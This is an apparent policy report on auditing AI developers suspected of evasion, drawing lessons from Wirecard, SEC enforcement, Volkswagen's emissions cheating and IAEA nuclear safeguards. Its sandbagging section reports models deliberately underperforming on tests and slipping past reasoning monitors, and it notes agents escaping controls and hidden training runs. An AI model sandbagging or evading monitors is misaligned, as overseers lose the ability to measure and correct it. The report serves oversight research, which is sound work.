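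A bank's confirmation is useful because the bank keeps its own records and usually has no reason to lie for the firm being audited. Both advantages disappear if the firm can write, choose or intercept the reply. The auditor therefore has to find the bank's contact details, send the request and receive the answer without the firm's help. The American standard on confirmations now requires auditors to confirm cash with the third party that holds it, or to examine that party's records directly.

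Even a direct reply isn't conclusive, and the PCAOB warns that an outsider colluding with the client can send a false confirmation. Both Philippine banks suspected that their own junior employees had helped produce the papers. Asking a bank's head office as well as the branch would make such collusion harder, and the central bank's records gave a further check whose result Wirecard could not easily have arranged.

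Wirecard also fits what Dyck and colleagues found about who uncovers fraud, since much of the early evidence came from an employee in Singapore and from journalists at the *Financial Times*. The German state didn't own Wirecard, but its financial regulator ended up protecting the company in 2019 by banning bets against its shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

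### Negligence, intent and the size of the penalty

American law leaves the question of intent until after an investigation. In the leading case, *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a Chicago brokerage accused its auditor of negligence. The brokerage's president had persuaded them to put money into escrow accounts that, like Wirecard's, did not exist, and had forbidden anyone else to open his mail. The customers argued that a competent auditor would have discovered the mail rule and asked about it. The Supreme Court held that to win damages under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main anti-fraud provision, they had to prove *scienter*, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and that negligence was not enough. Lower courts have generally accepted extreme recklessness as well.

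The SEC must meet the same requirement under section 10(b), but not under all of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers misleading statements in the sale of securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that negligence is enough under two parts of section 17(a). The SEC can therefore bring a lesser or a more serious charge over the same false statement, depending on the evidence about the writer's state of mind.

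Civil penalties follow a similar scale. The maximums below apply to each violation in cases the SEC brings in court under the Exchange Act. They are rounded and reflect the January 2025 inflation adjustment.

| Tier | What the SEC must show | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any violation | $12,000 | $118,000 |
| 2 | Fraud, deceit, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule | $118,000 | $591,000 |
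| 3 | Tier 2 conduct that caused, or seriously risked, substantial losses to others | $236,000 | $1.18 million |

These sums look small for a large company, but a court can set the penalty at the violator's gross gain if that is higher, and can also order the violator to hand over its profits. The SEC generally has five years to claim those profits, or ten if the violation involved scienter. Wilful violations can also lead to criminal prosecution and up to 20 years in prison.

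If one third of frauds are detected, the deterrence condition used for AI audits requires a penalty of twice the gain on top of the lost profit. The maximum gain-based penalty only equals the gain. Prison, private lawsuits and a fall in the company's market value have to make up the difference, and the fall in value may be large. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a company loses 25 percent of its equity value when a fraud is revealed. An AI developer that sells no shares to the public would avoid much of that loss.

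The tiers could transfer to AI fairly directly. A developer that forgot to run a filter and one that switched it off to save money might both face a basic penalty, but the second could face a much higher one if investigators proved its motive. Under the third tier, harm also matters separately from motive.

### Awards, cooperation credit and monitors

Since 2010 the SEC has paid people whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, and can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. In the year to September 2024 the SEC paid $255 million to 47 people, bringing the program's total to more than $2.2 billion. It received almost 25,000 tips that year, though two people sent more than half of them. Reward programs need staff to sort the useful reports from the rest. The SEC's rewards cover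 only breaches of securities law, so an employee who reports a dangerous AI model would qualify only if the company had also broken that law, for example by misleading investors.

Companies can benefit from coming forward too. Under a policy that the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, a company that promptly reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can avoid prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses those conditions can get 75 percent off the low end of the usual range of fines, and one that cooperates without reporting itself can get up to 50 percent off. These terms give a careless firm a reason to disclose what it finds, and a dishonest firm a reason to confess once it thinks an employee is about to report it.

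Without such pressure, many organisations do not report fraud to the authorities. The ACFE found that victim organisations referred only 54 percent of cases to law enforcement, and that fear of bad publicity was a factor in 35 percent of the cases they did not refer. Owners and executives who committed fraud also received no internal punishment more often than ordinary employees did, in 12 percent of cases compared with 2 percent.

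After a serious fraud, a court or prosecutor can appoint a *monitor*, an outsider who works inside the company and checks its conduct for a set period. WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had misreported billions of dollars in expenses. The SEC sued at once, and within about a week a federal judge had appointed Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, as monitor. His first tasks were to stop documents from being destroyed and to block improper payments to executives. A year later he made 78 recommendations for running the company, which WorldCom agreed to adopt. WorldCom would have had to answer to the judge if it had defied Breeden, whereas an ordinary auditor can only advise a client.

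Prosecutors still use monitors. TD Bank accepted one for three years when it pleaded guilty in October 2024 over failures to control money laundering. But monitors are expensive and intrusive, and in May 2025 the Criminal Division told its prosecutors to use them more sparingly and cap their fees.

### One baseline, with judgment afterwards

Auditors start with the same scepticism toward every company rather than first sorting companies into honest and dishonest ones. They investigate further when they find particular warning signs, and once enforcers have evidence, they decide who was careless and who lied. The starting point isn't perfectly uniform, because auditors must also consider whether a company's managers are under unusual pressure or have unusual opportunities to cheat. An outsider can mostly observe these pressures and opportunities, but the IAASB accepts that the auditor may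 be unable to observe the attitudes that let people justify a fraud.

This order suits AI oversight, where overseers also start with little evidence of honesty. AI auditors could adopt the scepticism immediately by presuming that a developer's leaders can override its safety controls, testing that possibility every year and treating an unexplained refusal as a reason for more work.

The later stages need legal powers. SEC investigators can subpoena documents and take testimony under oath, and a federal court can punish anyone who refuses. METR had no such power at Anthropic. Even with subpoenas, most of the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied ended in settlements that left intent unresolved, so an AI regulator should not expect a clear verdict each time.

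Subpoenas are also much harder to enforce abroad. For more than a decade, China prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar such companies from American exchanges if the refusals continued for three years, a period it later shortened to two. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the PCAOB reported full access. The threat worked because those companies wanted American investors, so it might not work on a laboratory that depends on state funding.

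## What evidence would expose an evasive AI developer?

An evasive developer can prepare for most of what auditors ask to see by making its documents consistent and rehearsing the staff who will meet them. The most useful evidence is the kind it can't easily prepare. Sometimes an outsider holds that evidence, as the banks did in Wirecard's case. In other cases, the firm would have to falsify so many records that somebody would probably make a mistake or talk.

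| What the firm hides | Evidence that could reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A training run it never declared | Compute accounting, which compares the work its chips could have done with the work it declared | Chips the auditor doesn't know about |
| A deployed model that differs from the tested one | A comparison of the tested model's answers with those ordinary customers get | Models that only the firm's own staff use |
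| Test scores below the model's real ability | Extra training on the tested task, and study of the model's internals | Honest models may improve too |
| An incident, such as an agent escaping its controls | Records kept by outsiders it affected, and reports from employees | Incidents that affected nobody outside |

### What AAL-3 gives an auditor

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect most concealment at AAL-3, where everything the company does is in scope by default. The auditors can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety and security. They stay for years and review major training runs and releases as they happen, while automated tools monitor the models and chip use for changes. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

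White-box access matters because a developer that knows an auditor's questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). Auditors with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model to see whether it has a dormant ability. Access to code, training data and the developer's own test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, helps auditors decide where to look. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

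An AAL-3 audit still depends on working monitoring tools and at least one honest, competent auditor. It could miss a firm that had corrupted the tools, collusion among several parties, or chips tampered with before delivery.

Researchers have run white-box tests on openly available models for years, but running them on a company's secret model requires a system for secure access. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried one such system by January 2026, using protected areas of a chip to keep each side's data private, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

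### Undeclared training runs

In compute accounting, auditors list the chips that a developer owns or rents, estimate how much work those chips could have done, and subtract the work recorded as training, testing or customer use.

A developer with 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. A hidden run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would use about 8 percent of that, or all the chips for 29 days. Records of chip use accurate to within 2 percent would show the gap, but records that could be off by 15 percent might not. With a million chips, the same run would use less than 1 percent of the year's capacity, so a fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as developers buy more hardware. Brundage and colleagues' sample AAL-3 finding covers only runs above an agreed size.

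A gap may have an innocent cause, such as idle chips, crashed jobs or experiments that researchers forgot to label. Brundage and colleagues note that a gap could mean that a company doesn't fully understand its own activities or that it is trying to mislead the auditors. The auditors would have to check job records and question the staff who run the machines.

The totals can also balance when the labels are wrong, for example if a firm records training as customer use. Auditors can test for this by sampling individual jobs. If the developer saved copies of a model at intervals during training, auditors can also repeat a short stretch between two copies and check whether they get the second one, though only for runs that the developer shows them.

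Auditors need records from suppliers, cloud companies or electricity providers to find chips they don't know about. The law does little to help them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises one Senate bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. MIRI argues that without such a requirement, the government can't be confident that it knows what companies are building.

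### Is the deployed model the one that auditors tested?

An auditor can check whether the public service uses the tested model by sending the same prompts to both. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two identical models will give different answers, and the auditor has to compare many answers.

In *Model Equality Testing*, published in 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin designed statistical tests of whether a service's answers match those of the original model, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Using about ten answers per prompt, a simple version had a median detection rate of 77 percent across a range of alterations, such as compressing the model. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had released. The companies may have compressed the models to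 save money, without intending to deceive anyone.

A more accurate check needs the developer's cooperation. *DiFR*, a November 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, assumes that the auditor has a trusted copy of the model and knows the random numbers the service used to choose each word. The auditor can then repeat the choices and look for disagreements. Within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), the method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork.

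Detection is harder when the provider adapts to the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that checks based only on text had trouble detecting subtle changes and providers that used a substitute model for only some requests. The provider may also recognize the auditor's requests, so the auditor needs answers that ordinary accounts have received, including old ones that customers have saved and agree to share.

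### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised when they were being tested for emissions. American regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds, and the software detected it from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

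The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The researchers connected portable analysers inside the cars to the exhaust pipes. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

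The results, published in May 2014, showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars that December. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials about the software, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The company formally admitted using the software the next month, in September 2015.

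The road tests worked because the researchers could use ordinary cars and measure the exhaust without Volkswagen's permission. AI auditors can also test a public product without the developer's permission, but not a model used only inside the company. Even after the road tests, Volkswagen explained the results away for more than a year and confessed only when regulators were withholding an approval it needed.

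### Depressed test scores

A model can *sandbag*, or score below its ability, because its developer trained or instructed it to, or because it learned to on its own. The auditor faces much the same measurement problem either way.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, had one team train five models, some of which sandbagged, or hid their ability, under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests of inputs and outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Methods that examined the models' internals worked better, though it was unclear whether the first team could have defeated them too. Extra training on just one correct example of the task brought out the sandbagging models' full ability. But extra training sometimes raised the scores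 of honest models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

Another approach is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel tested this in 2025 by telling models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while a second model monitored their reasoning. When models were told about the monitor and did underperform, it missed them 16 to 36 percent of the time. If each attempt were independent, a model that the monitor missed 36 percent of the time would go undetected five times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. A developer could improve those odds by training its model to write innocent-looking reasoning.

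To find out how dangerous a model is, an auditor can train it on the task and report the higher score as its ability, without settling whether anyone cheated. Proving that the developer lowered the original score would take other evidence, such as better results its own researchers recorded before the audit.

### Withheld incidents and the people who know about them

An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems leaves traces there, and the victim can report them. If the agent only disables a safeguard on the developer's own network, the evidence may be a few logs and the memories of the people on duty. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter is advocacy, but it concerns the incidents that outsiders are least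 likely to notice.

Reporting duties help expose evasive developers if the duties are clear. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the law's definition doesn't make clear whether some cybersecurity breaches count. The European Commission's reading is that they do. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that reading is persuasive but doesn't bind companies or courts. An evasive firm could leave such a breach unreported and later say it had read the law differently.

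Employees are the other main source of evidence, and AI companies have sometimes discouraged them from speaking. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise.

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting or using contracts to silence them. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a breach of the Act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made each report monthly and brief directors quarterly. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician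 who noticed thousands of chips running an unlisted project might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, though only when they have reason to think someone broke a law, and an undeclared training run may not be illegal.

US federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal in 2026. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which combined whistleblower protections with mandatory outside audits. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

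Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers. At AAL-4, the rewards would include payment for information about unaccounted compute. The SEC funds its whistleblower awards from the penalties violators pay, but an AI scheme would need another source of money if a hidden run broke no law that carried a fine.

### What an auditor can infer from a refusal

A developer with something to hide may refuse a request rather than fake an answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. They cite two financial auditing standards as precedents, but these are milder. When a financial auditor declines to give a clean opinion, investors learn only that the auditor doesn't know, whereas an auditor who draws an adverse inference assumes the missing evidence is probably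 unfavourable.

A developer's refusal is stronger evidence of evasion when fewer honest firms would refuse the same request. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is hiding a training run, and that a firm hiding one would refuse to show its job records 60 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of honest firms would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden run to 60 percent. If half of honest firms would refuse, because the records contain trade secrets and the auditor has no safe way to read them, the chance rises only to 23 percent.

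Auditors can learn more from a refusal if they make the request easy to accept. They could offer to read the records on the company's premises, or to use a program to answer one narrow question about them. A firm that rejects every such offer has fewer innocent explanations. Anthropic could have had many innocent reasons for dropping METR's planned check of its compute. Because the arrangement was voluntary, METR could do little more than disclose the decision.

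### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under most current plans, the developer does both. The most immediate example is the White House's voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it included independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with other measures, including board reviews, due in January. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company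 that misses the December deadline faces no penalty.

Several bills would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that allows up to five of these organizations, whose certificates would help a developer in court. Supporters say that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency and that competition will keep their standards high. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a writer from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, compares it to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. Such a test would suit a negligent developer, but an evasive one could design its product to pass, as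 Volkswagen did with laboratory emissions tests.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers who depend on developers for work have a financial reason to please them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress tried to limit this incentive by barring developers from tying evaluators' pay to the results. Such a rule would prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different evaluator the next year.

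The best evidence comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so they couldn't isolate the effect of payment. Judging a safety case is also harder than measuring smoke. Still, an AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement and fund the pool with a levy on developers.

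The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate audit. Another of the institute's posts compares this to fire insurance. A company that insures a whole street gains when fireproofing one house also protects the neighbours, a benefit the homeowner largely ignores.

Insurers may not want the job of auditing AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *why insurers may unwittingly become ai safety champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls they claim to have exist. It adds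 that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. A law could make access a condition of cover, but the insurer would then need the same evidence as any other auditor of an evasive firm. An insurer also has little reason to worry about losses above its policy limit, which the worst AI accidents might far exceed.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a model for paying auditors, because there is so little evidence about the alternatives. For an evasive developer, who chooses the auditor probably matters at least as much as who pays, because a firm that can choose its auditor can look for one that won't find a hidden server.

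### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can prepare for a team that visits for three weeks more easily than for an evaluator who works there all year. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models among the bill's provisions.

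By December 4 the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They consider the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which both rely on independent verification organizations. But most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which they call a very long wait given the pace of AI.

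Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also calls for a law that would put evaluators inside frontier companies. The proposal, which has not become law, includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

The most obvious objection to resident evaluators is that they could leak a company's trade secrets, carry ideas to a competitor or become a target for spies. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, thought on-site evaluation was ideal but not yet feasible, and warned that remote access exposed models to theft. METR and Redwood Research have since worked on site at OpenAI, so at least short visits are possible. Technical limits can reduce the risk further by letting evaluators run any analysis on a model without letting them copy its weights. Companies planning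 a merger already let small "clean teams" read secrets that they keep from everyone else. Confidential code need not rule out an audit either, since Europe's Digital Services Act gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

An AAL-3 audit's cost of several million dollars a year looks manageable, but finding the people to do it would be harder. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the world had a few hundred specialist AI safety evaluators, including roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, another non-profit. Placing ten residents at each of the accord's six companies would take 60 people, more than METR then employed. The methods are also incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including third-party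 audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

One objection is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's plan, as Axios reported in December. The worry is that leading companies will write rules that suit them and burden their rivals. Anthropic gave critics an example with its draft bill, which would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, saw the company's business interests behind the bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The risk of capture is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it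 counts less against having evaluators on site.

Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions or hope to work there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American power reactors and normally moves them after seven years at most. AI companies change much faster than reactors, and evaluators would spend a good part of a shorter posting learning where a company keeps its records.

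## How do nuclear inspectors decide how closely to check each state?

Resident inspectors at American reactors work for the government that licenses the plants. If the government itself might cheat, the inspectors have to answer to someone else, which for nuclear material is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

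The IAEA at first based how closely it inspected on the nuclear material and the type of plant, much as AI laws now base duties on training compute. Since the 1990s it has increasingly considered each state as a whole, including how well the state cooperates.

### Guarding against thieves and against governments

Two separate systems guard the same plutonium and uranium. One is *physical protection*, in which the government defends the material against thieves and saboteurs. The government decides which attackers a plant must be able to stop, licenses the operator and may supply armed guards. The IAEA recommends standards and sends advisers to states that ask for them, but it can't compel a state to follow its advice.

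*Safeguards* are the checks meant to detect a government that diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Here the government is the suspect.

Physical protection rules divide nuclear material into three categories by how useful it would be to a thief. The table compares the category thresholds with the *significant quantity*, the amount that matters most in safeguards. Uranium amounts are weights of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

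| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g | Over 15 g | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg | Over 15 g | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg | 75 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more | 75 kg |

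Category III material needs only an area with controlled access, while Category I material must be kept in an inner area within a protected zone, where nobody may work alone. The thresholds for theft are lower than the significant quantities, presumably because thieves could steal more than once and combine what they took.

The risk from spent reactor fuel depends heavily on the adversary. The fuel can be placed one category lower for physical protection because its radiation could kill a thief, but a government with shielded equipment can handle it safely and extract the plutonium.

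A store of nuclear material can therefore be secure against theft and still be easy for its owner to misuse, because guards who stop thieves will let a government truck through. RAND's security levels for AI companies have the same limit when the company itself is the suspect.

### Three numbers for every plant

From the late 1980s, the IAEA planned its inspections with a rulebook called the Safeguards Criteria, which relied on three numbers. The first was the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

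The second number was the *timeliness goal*, the time within which inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion of a significant quantity. It depends roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. *Direct-use* material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, though the state may first have to separate it from spent fuel.

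| Material | Example | Approximate conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material | Plutonium in spent fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Indirect-use material | Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

The third number was the detection probability, which the Criteria set at 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) or 90 percent (high), depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Suppose a store holds 200 canisters, each containing 1 kilogram of plutonium. To take a significant quantity, the state has to empty eight of them. Inspectors who measure six canisters at random have slightly more than a 20 percent chance of finding an empty one. They need to measure 17 for a 50 percent chance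 and 50 for a 90 percent chance.

Checking a quarter of the canisters is therefore enough for high confidence, whereas an auditor looking for one violation among 100 training runs has to examine 90. Inspectors can check a smaller share because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium, so the state has to leave several gaps. If the state instead took 40 grams from every canister, inspectors could detect the diversion by measuring any one of them, but only with an instrument that could detect a 4 percent shortfall.

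The Criteria were based on the pessimistic assumption that any state might be able to process diverted material for a weapon. Inspectors therefore checked a spent fuel pond about as closely in a country with no other nuclear industry as in one that knew how to extract plutonium. They spent much of their effort on Canada, Germany and Japan simply because those countries had so many plants.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

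Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year rather than monthly, because Iraq had less than a significant quantity of unirradiated highly enriched uranium. They checked for the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it.

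After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, and some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared. Iraqi officials later admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, they had also started preparing to extract the enriched uranium from the declared fuel and build a single weapon. The bombing that began in January 1991 interrupted them before they had diverted any fuel.

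Iraq's crash programme was the kind of diversion that the Criteria anticipated, and more frequent visits would have made it riskier for Iraq. No number of visits to the declared fuel would have revealed the secret enrichment. The inspectors had confirmed that Iraq's declaration was correct, but they had no good way to check whether it was complete.

North Korea soon presented a similar problem. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 it refused to let inspectors into two sites where they might have settled the question, and announced that it would leave the NPT.

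In response, the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed in 1992 that the agency had the right to ensure that all nuclear material in states like Iraq was under safeguards. In 1995 it said that safeguards should verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, and the first evaluation of a state as a whole followed that year.

In 1997 the Board approved the model for the *Additional Protocol*, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that adopts it must report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

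### The duties that each state has accepted

The IAEA can check only what a state has agreed to let it check, and there are three main kinds of agreement. A *comprehensive safeguards agreement* covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. An *item-specific agreement* covers only particular facilities, equipment or materials, such as an imported reactor. A *voluntary offer agreement* covers material in facilities that a nuclear-weapon state has offered and the IAEA has selected. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and the table divides them by agreement and by what the IAEA was able to conclude.

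| Agreement | States | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; it was still evaluating whether any was undeclared |
| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
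| Comprehensive, with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 15 | Nothing |
| Item-specific | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | 5 (China, France, Russia, UK, US) | Material in the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |

The 15 states in the fourth row have little or no nuclear material. Their old protocols suspend their duty to file an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. Silence from a state with no reactors is probably harmless, but the IAEA still treats it as an absence of evidence.

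The totals have changed only slightly since. By June 30, 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For 2025, the agency again reached its most favourable conclusion about 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026.

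The last two rows contain every state in the table that has nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, that most experts believe has them. These states face the narrowest checks. JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, counts only ten selected facilities across the five voluntary-offer states in 2024, while inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide that year.

Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, lists the facilities for 2022: a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China, one storage facility each in Russia and the United States, and three facilities each in France and Britain. The IAEA doesn't publish how many inspections it carries out in these countries.

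This arrangement follows from the NPT, which recognises the five as nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors have little reason to check that France isn't secretly diverting plutonium to weapons, because France openly has nuclear weapons. The five offered some of their civilian plants for inspection partly to reassure other countries that safeguards would not put those countries' industries at a commercial disadvantage.

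An AI agreement that copied this bargain would check the leading countries least. It could still help stop other countries from catching up, but it would give the United States and China almost no assurance about each other.

### Following one path to a weapon

For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA now plans its work through *acquisition path analysis*. Analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon and divide each into steps. In an example from the 2014 document, a state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a small research reactor. To get plutonium, it could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets (pieces of uranium designed to absorb neutrons), irradiate them in the reactor and extract the plutonium.

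The analysts turn each step into an objective for the inspectors. The table's last column lists the tools that another example in the document pairs with similar steps.

| Step | Where it would happen | What inspectors aim to detect | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium | Declared conversion plant | Missing uranium | Material accounts, inspections |
| Make targets | Undeclared workshop | Hidden manufacturing | Public information, visits under the Additional Protocol |
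| Irradiate the targets | Declared research reactor | Misuse of the reactor | Checks of the plant's design, inspections |
| Extract the plutonium | Undeclared plant | Hidden reprocessing | Public information, visits under the Additional Protocol |

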